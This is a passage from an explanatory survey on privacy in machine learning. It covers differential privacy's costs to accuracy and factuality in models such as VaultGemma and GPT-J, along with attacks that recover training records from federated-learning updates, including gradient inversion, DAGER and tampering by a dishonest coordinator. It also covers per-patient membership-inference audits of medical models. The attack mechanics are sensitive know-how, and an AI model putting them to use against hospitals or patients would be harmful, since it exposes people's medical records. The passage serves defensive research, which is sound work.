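| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
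| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 50 | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (trivia with no answer options) | near 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The largest gap is on TriviaQA, where VaultGemma answered 11.2% of the questions correctly and Gemma 3 1B answered 39.8%. Trivia questions require specific facts, many of which appear in few documents. The gap is much smaller on SocialIQA and BoolQ, which depend more on general language skills.

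Sinha and McKenna say that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. That slightly overstates VaultGemma's performance, because GPT-2 scored higher on three of the six benchmarks they share, and VaultGemma did barely better than guessing on ARC Challenge. DP may not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 1B, because Gemma 3 1B had a different data mixture and a newer training recipe.

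When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open language model pretrained entirely with DP. No larger one appears to have followed by December 2026, and researchers publishing in autumn 2026 still used VaultGemma as their example of private pretraining.

### More false statements

Multiple-choice benchmarks do not show what a model writes when it lacks a fact. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) measured this for both private fine-tuning and private pretraining.

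They fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model with no training data from after 2020, to write an article from its title. They collected 231 science articles and 124 articles on AI that appeared on Wikipedia after that date and mixed them with 20,000 others. The privacy guarantee covered sequences of 512 tokens. The AI set included several articles on overlapping topics, such as the company DeepSeek and its chatbot, so that a private model had some chance of learning about them.

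The researchers then asked each model for articles on the same topics and scored them with FactScore. FactScore uses a language model to split a text into single claims and check each against a reference, in this case the real Wikipedia article. The score is the percentage of claims the reference supports. To study pretraining, they ran the same test on VaultGemma and ordinary models without fine-tuning them.

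| Model | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 |
| VaultGemma 1B (ε = 2) | 43.2 | 39.5 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 27.7 | 39.1 |

Fine-tuning without DP raised GPT-J's score by about five points on the AI topics and four on the science topics. With DP, the science score rose by about one and a half points, while the AI score rose by one point at ε = 16 and fell slightly at ε = 8. The differences between fine-tuning with and without DP were statistically significant except on the AI topics at ε = 16. DP prevented most of the improvement but did not make GPT-J clearly less truthful than it was before fine-tuning. The model continued to write confident articles about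 things it had not learned.

One test topic was AlphaEvolve, an AI system that Google uses to discover algorithms. The model fine-tuned without DP wrongly described it as a tool for generating molecular structures. Both DP models described it as a shooter video game and added details about weapons, enemies or the studio behind it.

Private pretraining had a larger effect. VaultGemma scored about 9 points below Gemma 3 on AI topics and 11 below on science. On science it did no better than GPT-2, which predates the articles and was trained without Wikipedia. VaultGemma beat GPT-2 by 15 points on AI topics, so it had learned something about much-discussed subjects. Gemma 2 2B had the same data mixture as VaultGemma but twice the parameters, so the comparison still lacks a model trained without differential privacy that matches VaultGemma's exact size and data.

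The judgments of FactScore's checking model often differed from people's on whether the article supported a claim, so Ramesh and colleagues asked five computer science graduate students to check claims from 30 AI articles. Where both models had scored at least 50%, the annotators rated 51% of the ordinary model's claims correct, compared with 43% for the model with ε = 16. The share of claims that the source article supported fell from 54% to 32%. Where both models had scored below 50%, accuracy was about equally poor, at 18% and 17%.

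Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's quality, did not reveal the problem. It is low when a model assigns high probability to the real next token. The private models often had lower (better) perplexity than the ordinary one on these topics, but their articles contained fewer supported claims. Perplexity depends on how accurately a model predicts grammar and common phrases as well as facts, so a hospital that judged a private model by perplexity alone could overlook a rise in false statements.

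### Flattened predictions

Ramesh and colleagues traced the errors to the probabilities the models assign to possible next tokens. At each position in the new articles, they counted how many tokens covered 90% of the probability. The count was higher for the private models, and higher still under a stricter ε. The private models put less probability on the most likely token and more on the alternatives.

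Users can deliberately flatten a model's predictions by raising the sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random but does not change how it ranks the tokens. DP training did change the rankings on the new topics, so a wrong word could become more likely than the right one. On topics from GPT-J's original training data, the rankings stayed the same, and the researchers found no significant difference in factual accuracy between the private and ordinary models.

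To isolate the effect, the researchers ran a toy experiment with 25,000 possible statements linking a person, a food and a place. They made 2,000 of these true, fitted a simple model to 200 examples by counting which word followed which, then generated 3,000 statements. Adding DP noise to the counts gave some probability to word pairs that had never occurred, and the share of false statements rose steadily with the noise. When they instead duplicated some of the true examples, the share fell modestly. The model is far simpler than a neural network, so the experiment illustrates the explanation but does not prove that the same thing happens in GPT-J.

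### How often a fact must recur

The researchers also tested how often a fact has to appear before a private model learns it. They invented facts, such as the capitals and currencies of fictional countries, and placed each one in the training data between 1 and 60 times. They trained GPT-2 on the data for 15 passes and counted a fact as learned if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least one half.

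Without noise, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that occurred once per pass through the training data. At ε = 30 it needed 60 occurrences per pass, and at ε of 13 or less it learned none of the facts. A GPT-2 that started from random weights, as in pretraining, needed 30 occurrences per pass even at ε = 1,311 and learned none of the facts at any stricter setting. For the pretrained model at ε = 1,311, the paper gives the threshold as 7 in one place and 30 in another.

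The need for repetition follows from the guarantee itself. Suppose that without a certain fact in its training data, a model would give the right answer with probability $p$. If the fact occurs in $k$ sequences, group privacy allows the probability to rise to at most $e^{k\varepsilon}p$, ignoring δ. For the model to answer correctly half the time, the number of sequences must satisfy

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(0.5/p)}{\varepsilon}.$$

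If $p$ is one in a million and ε is 2, as for VaultGemma, the fact must occur in at least seven sequences. At ε = 0.5, it must occur in at least 27. These minimums follow from the definition of DP, so no improvement in training methods can lower them while keeping the guarantee.

The differential privacy inequality applies equally to private and useful text, so a model that cannot reveal a patient's phone number found in one note also cannot learn a drug reaction reported in one note. For a hospital, the rare observations that doctors most want a model to remember are also the ones most likely to identify someone.

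However, the thresholds in the GPT-2 experiment are much higher than the inequality requires. At ε = 13, the inequality sets no meaningful limit on learning a fact that occurs 60 times, yet the model did not learn it. This was because of the noise in that setup, which had only 580 examples per pass and a batch size of 64. At the strictest setting, the noise on each weight, relative to the clipping length, was about 13,000 times what it was in VaultGemma. A larger dataset would lower the thresholds, so 60 occurrences is not a general rule for hospitals.

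The guarantee also does not require a model to invent an answer when it has not learned one, and the model could respond that it does not know. Ramesh and colleagues did not test whether further training could teach private models to do this, but they expect that it would reduce false statements without eliminating them.

### Ordinary pretraining followed by private fine-tuning

Pretraining a model on public text without DP, then applying DP only while fine-tuning it on the sensitive data, reduces the loss in performance. The model has already learned the language and much of the subject, so it has less to learn through the noise. LoRA helps too, because it trains far fewer weights. In the hospital example, the noise was 13 times $C$ for a billion weights, but it would be 0.4 times $C$ for a million.

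Google now promotes this approach. In the June talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented a workflow for fine-tuning Gemma models on a company's own data with the software library Google used for VaultGemma.

How much accuracy a model loses with DP depends heavily on the starting model. Noor and colleagues, who found that no attack extracted their planted email addresses and phone numbers after DP fine-tuning, also measured accuracy on three tasks: sorting news stories into four topics, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and listing the personal details in a text. For this comparison, they chose each model's settings to maximise accuracy. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without DP and with ε = 8.

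| Model | News topics | Sentence pairs | Personal details, exact list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 93 → 87 | 87 → 80 | 98 → 87 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 92 → 86 | 81 → 73 | 95 → 73 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90 → 77 | 80 → 48 | 95 → 47 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 91 → 84 | 60 → 38 | 92 → 63 |

Gemma 2 2B lost at most 11 points on any task, while Llama 3.2 1B lost half of its accuracy on the lists of personal details and about two fifths on sentence pairs. VaultGemma is the only one of the four models with a privacy guarantee for both pretraining and fine-tuning data. On sentence pairs, it scored only 5 points above the 33% expected from guessing.

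Tightening ε from 8 to 3 lowered performance by at most about two more points on the first two tasks, and no attack extracted anything at either value. A hospital that has already accepted the loss at ε = 8 therefore has a good reason to choose the stronger guarantee of ε = 3.

Clipping did not cause the losses. In a separate experiment with identical settings for all three training methods, models trained with clipping but no noise were about as accurate as ordinary ones, or better. Tuning had a large effect on accuracy. VaultGemma classified 48% of news stories correctly at ε = 5 under the shared settings, which included batches of only 64 examples, and 83% under settings chosen for accuracy.

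The most favourable recent result comes from the software company JetBrains. In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune a four-billion-parameter code model on the company's internal code, with and without DP. On a measure of how closely the model's suggestions matched the real code, the original model scored 69.3, the ordinary fine-tuned version 75.3 and the DP version 74.8. The DP version kept about 92% of the gain from fine-tuning on that measure, and roughly 70% on two others. It was trained on 80,000 examples, a hundredth as many as the ordinary version.

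The guarantee was weak, though, with ε of about 30. The AUC of a membership inference attack fell from 0.90 to 0.61. Grigorenko and colleagues call this close to random guessing, but 0.61 still gives the attacker a real advantage. They did not test a model trained without DP on the same 80,000 examples, so DP may not account for all of the fall. The model is for research only.

Evidence on clinical text is mixed. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compared ways to stop models from leaking personal details, including tests on hospital discharge summaries. DP reduced leakage the most, with little loss in performance. In a comparison of Llama models with one to eight billion parameters, however, DP gave the best protection only for the smallest model. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others, did better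 on the larger ones. No method removed all leakage.

*What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) includes a test of a version of GPT-2 on clinical notes. The model's perplexity on its training notes was 7.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and between 27 and 33 after fine-tuning with DP, for ε values from about 6 down to 0.2. The private models did equally well on notes they had not seen, so they had learned general features of clinical writing and very little about individual notes. Part of the ordinary model's lower perplexity comes from memorization, so the real loss in quality is smaller than this gap suggests.

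Researchers disagree about whether the noise also damages what the model already knew. *DP-SelFT* (2026) argues that large pretrained models can be fragile, so private fine-tuning must avoid harming useful structure in the weights. It cites losses of several points on GLUE, a standard set of language tests, even with LoRA. But Ramesh and colleagues found that GPT-J kept its earlier factual knowledge. Both can be true, since a model may retain its facts and still learn a new task poorly.

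Private fine-tuning leaves the pretraining data without a guarantee. Google's VaultGemma team warns in its technical report that calling a model trained this way private can create a false sense of security, because it may already have memorized personal details from its pretraining data. This matters more to a company whose sensitive data is in the pretraining set than to a hospital whose patient notes enter only at fine-tuning.

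### Unequal losses between groups

Average accuracy can hide larger losses for small groups, and there is reason to expect such losses from DP training. Suppose a batch contains 990 routine notes and 10 from patients with a rare disease, with $C = 1$ and σ = 4. After clipping, the routine notes together contribute at most 0.99 to the averaged gradient, and the rare ones at most 0.01. The noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 0.004, so the routine notes' contribution can be about 250 times as large as the noise, but the rare notes' contribution only 2.5 times. Clipping can add to the disadvantage, because unusual examples tend to have longer gradients, which are shortened more.

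Ramesh and colleagues list earlier studies that found such effects in statistical estimates, classifiers and language models. One of the first was *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) by Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov. Other researchers have developed training methods that spread the loss more evenly, for example by minimising the error of the worst-off group.

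Recent work on language models gives less evidence about groups of people. Noor, Grigorenko and Ramesh and their colleagues report averages over whole test sets, with no breakdown by the people the texts describe. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* does show that accuracy losses vary between medical subjects. After Qwen-3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, was trained on medical text with DP, its accuracy hardly changed on college biology or on a set of medical exam questions, but it fell by 19.7% on clinical knowledge and by 17.2% on questions about biomedical research papers.

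## Attacks on federated learning

Federated learning adds no noise, so it avoids the accuracy losses of differential privacy (DP). Many descriptions of it treat keeping records on site as enough protection. In *GradualDiff-Fed*, Faiyaz and Salman (2025) present a federated method for fine-tuning language models on medical text. They write that keeping data on the original devices reduces privacy risks and fits the main US and EU privacy laws, HIPAA and the GDPR, but they leave the question of what their updates leak for future work.

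Gasmi, Alanazi and colleagues (2026) say in *Privacy-Preserving Hybrid GA–LSTM Ensemble for Typhoid Detection Using Optimised Clinical Feature Selection* that federated averaging protects patients. But their method searches one central copy of all the records to choose the most useful clinical measurements before dividing the records among simulated hospitals. This harmed nobody because the data were public and anonymised, but real hospitals using the method would have to pool their records for that step.

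Even when the records stay on site, the updates are calculated from them, and in the simplest case a coordinator can recover a record from an update with one division.

### How an update can reveal a record

Suppose a hospital trains a small network on patient records written as lists of numbers, and the network begins with a linear layer. Each neuron in that layer multiplies the inputs $x$ by its weights $w$ and adds a constant $b$, called the bias:

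$$z = w \cdot x + b.$$

Let $e = \partial \ell / \partial z$ be the rate at which the model's error $\ell$ changes with $z$. The chain rule then gives the two gradients that the hospital sends:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = e\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = e.$$

The coordinator can recover $x$ by dividing the weight gradient, $ex$, by the bias gradient, $e$. If a patient's scaled age is 0.7, scaled blood pressure is 0.4 and HIV status is 1, and $e$ is −0.2, the hospital sends a weight gradient of (−0.14, −0.08, −0.2) and a bias gradient of −0.2. Dividing the first by the second gives the patient's original values, (0.7, 0.4, 1). If the hospital sends new weights instead of gradients, a coordinator who knows the learning rate can work out the gradients from the change in the weights.

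Batches make this harder. If a second patient has the values (0.3, 0.8, 0) and an $e$ of 0.6, the summed gradients are (0.04, 0.4, −0.2) for the weights and 0.4 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives (0.1, 1, −0.5), which matches neither patient's values.

However, many networks set a neuron's output to zero whenever $z$ is negative, and a patient for whom the output is zero adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one patient in the batch activates a neuron, the division still returns that patient's record exactly. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) extend this in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*. They recover the records that individual neurons isolate and check that each candidate would have produced the gradients they observed. They then use the coordinator's copy of the model to calculate those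 records' share of the gradients, and subtract it. This leaves other neurons with only one record each, and the process repeats.

A coordinator who followed the protocol and only inspected the gradients recovered 99.7% of the images in batches of 64 from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The recovery rate was 94.7% for batches of 128 and 17.5% for 256. On motion-sensor readings, which are closer to hospital measurements, the recovery rate fell from 100% for batches of 64 to 47.5% for 128. A dishonest coordinator who adjusted the biases before sending out the model recovered 98% of a batch of 300 images.

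These tests used a two-layer network with random initial weights and one gradient per participant, which favours the attacker. But the attack finds unusual records first, because they activate neurons that few others do, and this should worry hospitals. In one batch of 256 images, it recovered 61 before it stalled, mostly the least typical ones.

### Images

Most networks do not allow such a neat division, so attackers usually search for the data instead, a method called gradient inversion. Zhu, Liu and Han introduced it in 2019 in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. The attacker starts with random noise $x$, calculates the gradient it would produce, and compares that with the gradient the participant sent for the real data $x^*$. The attacker then adjusts $x$ repeatedly to reduce the difference $d$:

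$$\min_x\; d\big(\nabla_\theta \ell(x),\ \nabla_\theta \ell(x^*)\big).$$

The 2019 attack worked on small, simple networks. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues recovered larger images from deeper networks, partly by favouring guesses whose neighbouring pixels are similar, as they are in photographs.

More recent work questions how far these results apply to real systems. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, concludes that such attacks pose a limited threat under practical local training. *ARES* (2026), which proposes a stronger attack by a dishonest coordinator, notes that search-based attacks usually work only on batches of fewer than 64 images.

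The most careful evidence against the practicality of these attacks comes from Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. The attacker tried to reconstruct a training image from a batch of one, knowing its correct label. Only one of five modern image classifiers, Swin-T, leaked a partly recognisable picture, and adding a second image to the batch reduced that to noise. Three models that locate objects in photographs also resisted the attack when participants trained them in the usual way.

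Small design choices could decide whether the attack worked. In an older network called ResNet-18, the attack's success depended on whether normalisation came before or after a layer's main calculation. Valadi and colleagues warn that their conclusions do not cover common medical-imaging setups, whose small networks and low-resolution images resemble the ones they could attack. They did not study dishonest coordinators or attackers who already have a model of what the images look like, and they tested each setting on a single target image. Several of them work for Scaleout Systems, which develops federated-learning software.

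### Text

The results for images do not apply to language models, because text consists of tokens from a known list that an attacker can test one at a time, while an image can take a practically unlimited number of values.

*DAGER* (2024) exploits this. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the gradient of its first attention layer is built entirely from the embeddings of the participant's tokens. If $Z$ holds those embeddings as rows and $Q = ZW$ is the layer's output for weights $W$, then

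$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = Z^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial Q}.$$

Every column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the participant's embeddings. If the batch contains fewer tokens than an embedding has dimensions, the columns span only a subspace of the embedding space. The embeddings of tokens in the batch lie in this subspace, and those of other tokens almost certainly do not. The coordinator tests every token in the vocabulary, keeps those whose embeddings lie in the subspace, and then uses the second layer's gradient to assemble them into sentences one token at a time.

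The table shows the percentage of words that the attack recovered from short film reviews, when the participant sent a single gradient.

| Model | Numbers per embedding | 16 reviews | 32 reviews | 64 reviews | 128 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 100 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 4,096 | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

Larger models have longer embeddings, so they leak more text. For the Llama model, eight clinical notes of 500 tokens would fit under the limit set by the embedding length, but nine would not. Above the limit, the attack gets worse gradually at first, as the GPT-2 results on other datasets show.

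The attack still worked when a participant took several local training steps before sending an update. With GPT-2, the participant made ten passes over 16 reviews in batches of four (40 steps) and sent only the final result. The attack recovered 95% of the words, or 84% when the learning rate was five times higher. A hospital that trains on thousands of notes between updates is far outside this range, and the number of tokens should make this particular test fail.

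### Updates from small adapters

Hospitals that fine-tune a large model together would probably exchange only LoRA weights, because the updates are much smaller, which also gives an attacker less information. DAGER recovered about 94% to 95% of the text from LoRA updates, but at rank 256 (the rank is the width of the added weight matrices). *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) points out that the attack works only if the batch has no more tokens than the rank, which is typically between 1 and 64. At rank 16, the attack is therefore limited to batches of at most 16 tokens, about one sentence.

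Sami and colleagues get around the limit by assuming the coordinator is dishonest. The coordinator usually supplies the pretrained model, so it can tamper with the numbers that encode each token's position. In the tampered model, a single token dominates each column of the LoRA gradient, and LoRA weights in different layers expose different tokens. The attack worked on text and images.

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, needed no tampering. They studied a different kind of adapter from LoRA, a small trainable block with its own activation function, including one placed directly after the embeddings. They used that adapter's gradients to infer which words a batch contained, then assembled grammatical sentences that fitted the gradients of later adapters. They recovered more than 99% of the text in batches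 of up to 128 sentences, on models including the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Their attack does not apply directly to LoRA, so the choice of adapter can matter more than how few weights it trains.

For image models with LoRA, *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) tested updates covering 16 images and two to eight local steps. One attack using an image generator improved steadily as the number of steps grew, while another became slightly worse, though not by a statistically significant amount. Local steps are therefore an unreliable defence when the dataset is small.

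### What secure aggregation hides

All of these attacks require the coordinator to see one participant's update. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the total of the updates. In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) added a version of it to their fine-tuning experiments with very little extra computation.

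Secure aggregation can still leak data through the sum it reveals. If four hospitals each send one gradient from 32 reviews, the sum is, apart from a constant factor, the gradient of a single batch of 128. The DAGER test applies to that sum as it would to one participant's batch. Secure aggregation helps by making the batch larger and removing the label that links each text to a hospital, but a clinical note may name the hospital. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi add that secure aggregation alone does not stop membership inference, which is why developers typically combine it with DP.

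With few participants, the total can also reveal a lot about each of them. Suppose two hospitals average their models, and hospital A, with 60% of the data, sends a weight of 0.50. If the new average is 0.46, A can calculate that B sent (0.46 − 0.6 × 0.50) / 0.4 = 0.40. Repeating this for every weight gives A all of B's update. With 20 hospitals, one hospital can recover another's update this way only if the other 18 cooperate with it.

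A dishonest coordinator has further options:

- It can send the target hospital the normal model and everyone else a model whose neurons never activate. The others then return gradients of zero, and the total is the target's update. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese described this attack in 2022.
- It can fill a round with invented participants and subtract their known updates from the total. This is easier among anonymous phones than in a consortium whose members know each other.
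- It can send everyone the same tampered model, built so that individual records stay separable in the sum.

The cryptography works correctly in all three cases. Participants can defeat the first trick by checking that they all received the same model, and the second by verifying who is taking part. For the third, *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a statistical check of the model's weights before local training begins. It reports that the check flags the full range of known attacks of this kind, and argues that they therefore pose no serious threat to practical systems. That conclusion holds only if participants run the check and attackers do not design their changes to pass it. Sami and colleagues note that users often download pretrained models without verifying them.

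### Memorization in the jointly trained model

Every participant receives the finished model, so any of them can query it for the others' data. Bossy and colleagues simulated three institutions, each with a different set of medical questions and answers. They added real clinical records, from a research collection describing 296 patients, to the training data and repeated 30% of the records ten times. After five rounds of training, they ran the usual extraction test on 50-token passages from the records.

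Before fine-tuning, the models reproduced fewer than 0.06% of the passages. When participants jointly trained all the weights, the models memorized the records at rates Bossy and colleagues call alarmingly high. LoRA reduced memorization by up to a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy. Federated training usually led to less memorization than training on pooled data, but the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 memorized slightly more under federated training.

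In tests on pooled data with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the LoRA rank strongly affected the share of repeated records that the model reproduced word for word. That share was 0.3% at rank 16, 21% at rank 64, and about 50% at rank 1,024. For records without repetition, it stayed below 1% at every rank. Accuracy on medical questions ranged only from 51% to 54%, so hospitals would lose little accuracy by choosing a low rank. A low rank also blocks the unmodified DAGER attack, but neither protection is guaranteed.

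An attacker in one hospital may not know how another hospital's notes begin. In *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025) therefore prompted a jointly trained model with one participant's text and checked the output for another's. They used three participants and a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, and counted copies, paraphrases and passages with the same ideas using a plagiarism detector.

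| Task | Prompts that produced the same participant's text | Prompts that produced another participant's text |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 1.45% | 0.81% |
| Dialogue | 1.53% | 1.45% |
| Summarisation | 0.34% | 0.05% |
| Classification | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for classification mean little, because the model's answers were too short for the detector. Some of the matches between participants may be stock phrases common to both sets of text, which would explain why the two dialogue figures are almost equal. Udsa and colleagues found no consistent difference between federated and pooled training. Prompts triggered memorization more often with federated training for question answering (2.9% of prompts against 2.2%) and dialogue, but less often for summarisation.

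*Simple Yet Effective* (2025) gave the attacker more help by supplying the openings of every participant's texts. After ten rounds, the federated models reproduced less of the texts than a model trained on pooled data, but clearly more than one with no fine-tuning. Together, these experiments suggest that federated averaging sometimes reduces memorization but does not reliably remove it.

### Who adds the noise

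Developers can add DP to federated training in three standard ways. These differ in who adds the noise, and so in whom the participants must trust. In each, participants first clip their updates to a maximum length $C$, as DP-SGD does with individual gradients. Noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma C$ then hides the difference that one participant makes.

| Arrangement | Who adds the noise | What the coordinator sees | Noise on each weight of the average, $n$ participants |
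|---|---|---|---|
| Central DP | The coordinator, once | Every update | $\sigma C/n$ |
| Local DP | Each participant, in full | Noisy updates | $\sigma C/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Distributed DP | Each participant, a small share | The noisy total, through secure aggregation | $\sigma C/n$ |

Central DP is the simplest option, but it doesn't protect against a coordinator who reads the updates before adding noise. Distributed DP protects against this without the extra noise of local DP, if enough participants are honest. If half the participants reveal their shares of the noise to the coordinator, the remaining noise is 71% as large as planned.

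Adding noise to a finished update also doesn't protect the training steps that produced it. *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes leakage at the coordinator, at the participant, and from the gradients of single examples during local training. In experiments with images of digits and faces, *Gradient-Leakage Resilient Federated Learning* (2021) found that adding noise to each example's gradient mitigated all three kinds, but adding it once per participant did not protect against the third. An attacker needs access to the participant's computer to exploit the third kind, so hospitals with secure machines may accept the risk.

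Chen and colleagues found DP more effective against their adapter attack than deleting small gradient values, but say that it significantly damaged the model.

### Hiding a phone and hiding a hospital

The privacy unit in federated learning can be a whole participant, so the guarantee covers everything a phone user typed. Whether this is practical depends on the number of participants, because the noise must be large enough to hide any one participant's contribution.

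Suppose participants jointly train a million LoRA weights over 100 rounds, with a goal of ε = 2 for each participant. As in DP-SGD, with $n$ participants in place of the batch size, the noise in the average has length $1{,}000\,\sigma C/n$, while the average update is never longer than $C$.

With ten million phones, the coordinator can draw 10,000 at random for each round. Each phone has a 0.1% chance of entering a given round, so σ = 1 is enough. The noise has length 0.1 × $C$, which leaves a usable signal, as in the keyboard models that companies train on phones.

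With 20 hospitals, all of them take part in every round, so random selection adds no privacy. Reaching ε = 2 with δ = 0.00001 requires a σ of about 20, which gives the noise a length of 1,000 × $C$ and makes the training signal disappear. The only remedy is to find thousands more hospitals, since more computation would not help.

A hospital federation must therefore protect patients or individual records. If the 20 hospitals hold 50,000 notes each, they have a million in total, and each step can use 10,000 notes, 500 from each hospital. With the same σ and number of steps as in the earlier DP-SGD example, each note again has ε = 1.26, and the noise in the average gradient has a length of 0.4 × $C$. This requires the hospitals to combine their gradients through secure aggregation at every step. If each hospital instead runs DP-SGD alone and adds all the noise itself, the noise in the average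 is about 1.8 × $C$, but the hospitals don't have to trust the coordinator or each other, and they can communicate much less often.

Such a guarantee does not hide facts about a hospital as a whole, such as an outbreak that appears in hundreds of its notes. It also weakens for patients who attend several hospitals, just as it does for a diagnosis that appears in several patients' notes. The hospitals cannot correct for shared patients without matching records across sites to identify them.

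### The case for federation

These attacks don't make a central store safer than federation. A thief can copy a pooled database at any time while it exists, and gets every record in readable form, including records never used in training. An attacker on a federation has to obtain the updates, which the coordinator can delete after each round, and usually needs small batches, a suitable model or control of the coordinator to reconstruct records from them. Federation also lets each hospital keep control of its records and stop contributing, and it removes the need for a legal agreement to transfer the records to someone else.

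Overstating the attacks also does harm. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy regulator, IMY, concluded in 2023 that the local model weights might contain sensitive information, and that one participant could reconstruct another's data, though not easily. The project was not extended. With only two providers, the concern was reasonable, because each could have calculated the other's update from the average. Secure aggregation would not have prevented this, but more participants or record-level DP could have reduced the risk.

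Swedish policy has since become more favourable. Valadi and colleagues cite a 2026 government inquiry into data sharing as part of a shift towards treating federated learning as a way to share data responsibly, provided the organisations involved assess the specific privacy risks.

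## Patient-by-patient audits of medical models

Federated learning changes where records are kept during training, so it offers no defence against someone who queries the finished model. Knolle, Menten and colleagues make this point in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (*Nature*, 2026), which measured how well an outsider could tell whose records a medical model had trained on. They calculated a figure for each patient, whereas earlier audits usually gave one for a whole dataset.

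### Scoring one patient at a time

The researchers used seven datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of skin photographs, retinal images, mammograms, heart tracings and emergency-department records. The smallest holds 16,523 images and the largest 418,007 records from 201,213 patients. Their models were classifiers, which take a record and return a probability for each answer on a fixed list, such as a 78% chance of pneumonia. Most had about 1.5 million parameters.

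For each dataset, the team trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. For any given record, 100 models had therefore trained on it and 100 had not. The researchers compared the probabilities that the two groups gave to the correct answer, converted to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so that they roughly follow a bell curve. The attack AUC for that record is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2+\sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right),$$

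where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's log-odds, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose models typically give the right diagnosis 95% if they trained on an X-ray and 80% if they did not, and σ is 0.6 in both groups. The attack AUC is 0.97. If the first figure is 82%, it is only 0.56.

A patient's score is the highest among all their records, because recognising one record is enough to expose the patient. Taking the highest also inflates the score by chance, but only slightly. With 200 models, the standard error of a record's AUC is at most about 0.04, so a patient with 18 unexposed mammograms would score roughly 0.57 instead of 0.5.

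In every dataset, the average attack did little better than guessing, yet it singled out a small number of patients almost perfectly. Knolle and colleagues add that the stricter measure Carlini and colleagues proposed in 2021, which counts how many training-set members an attack catches at a very low false-alarm rate, also understates the danger to these patients. An attacker can find out which patients are worth targeting by training comparison models with and without a record and measuring how far apart the two groups lie.

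### What the attacker needs

According to TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), the university's announcement of the study, an attacker needs access to the model, a record of the targeted person, and computers running models built on similar data. The attack needs only one query about that record, and the query looks like ordinary use.

The attacker doesn't always need the whole record. For the emergency-department data, the researchers kept only 20 items that an outsider might learn, such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. For the heart tracings, they kept only one of the twelve signals. This weakened the attack overall, but some patients still had high scores.

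Comparison models are also easier to get than they might seem. Knolle and colleagues attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models, one trained on images from Stanford and the other on images from a Boston hospital. They used a single existing model, trained on a third dataset, for comparison, and needed no specialised hardware. On 25,000 images from each hospital, the attack AUC was 0.61 for the Stanford model and 0.65 for the Boston one.

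Those two figures are hard to interpret as evidence of memorization because all the members came from one hospital and all the non-members from the other. A model may be more confident about images from the hospital that supplied its training data, even images it never trained on. Knolle and colleagues warn that the results are not comparable with those of a standard test, but argue that a real attacker would face the same mixture.

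Learning that a patient's data trained a medical model reveals a diagnosis only if the training cohort was narrow, such as cancer patients, and reveals little if the cohort was the general population. In a hypothetical case from TUM's announcement, an insurer learns years after a patient's recovery that their data trained a tumour-analysis model, and raises their premium without giving a reason. According to *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce the risk of memorizing sensitive data but does not explicitly address membership inference, which means inferring whether someone's data was used in training.

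### Larger models

The researchers then trained larger models on the skin photographs and counted the patients for whom the attack's AUC was at least 0.95. This dataset has no patient identifiers, so they treated each image as a separate patient.

| Model | Image size (pixels) | Share with attack AUC of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Small residual network (WRN-28-2) | 64 × 64 | none |
| Larger residual network (WRN-40-4) | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
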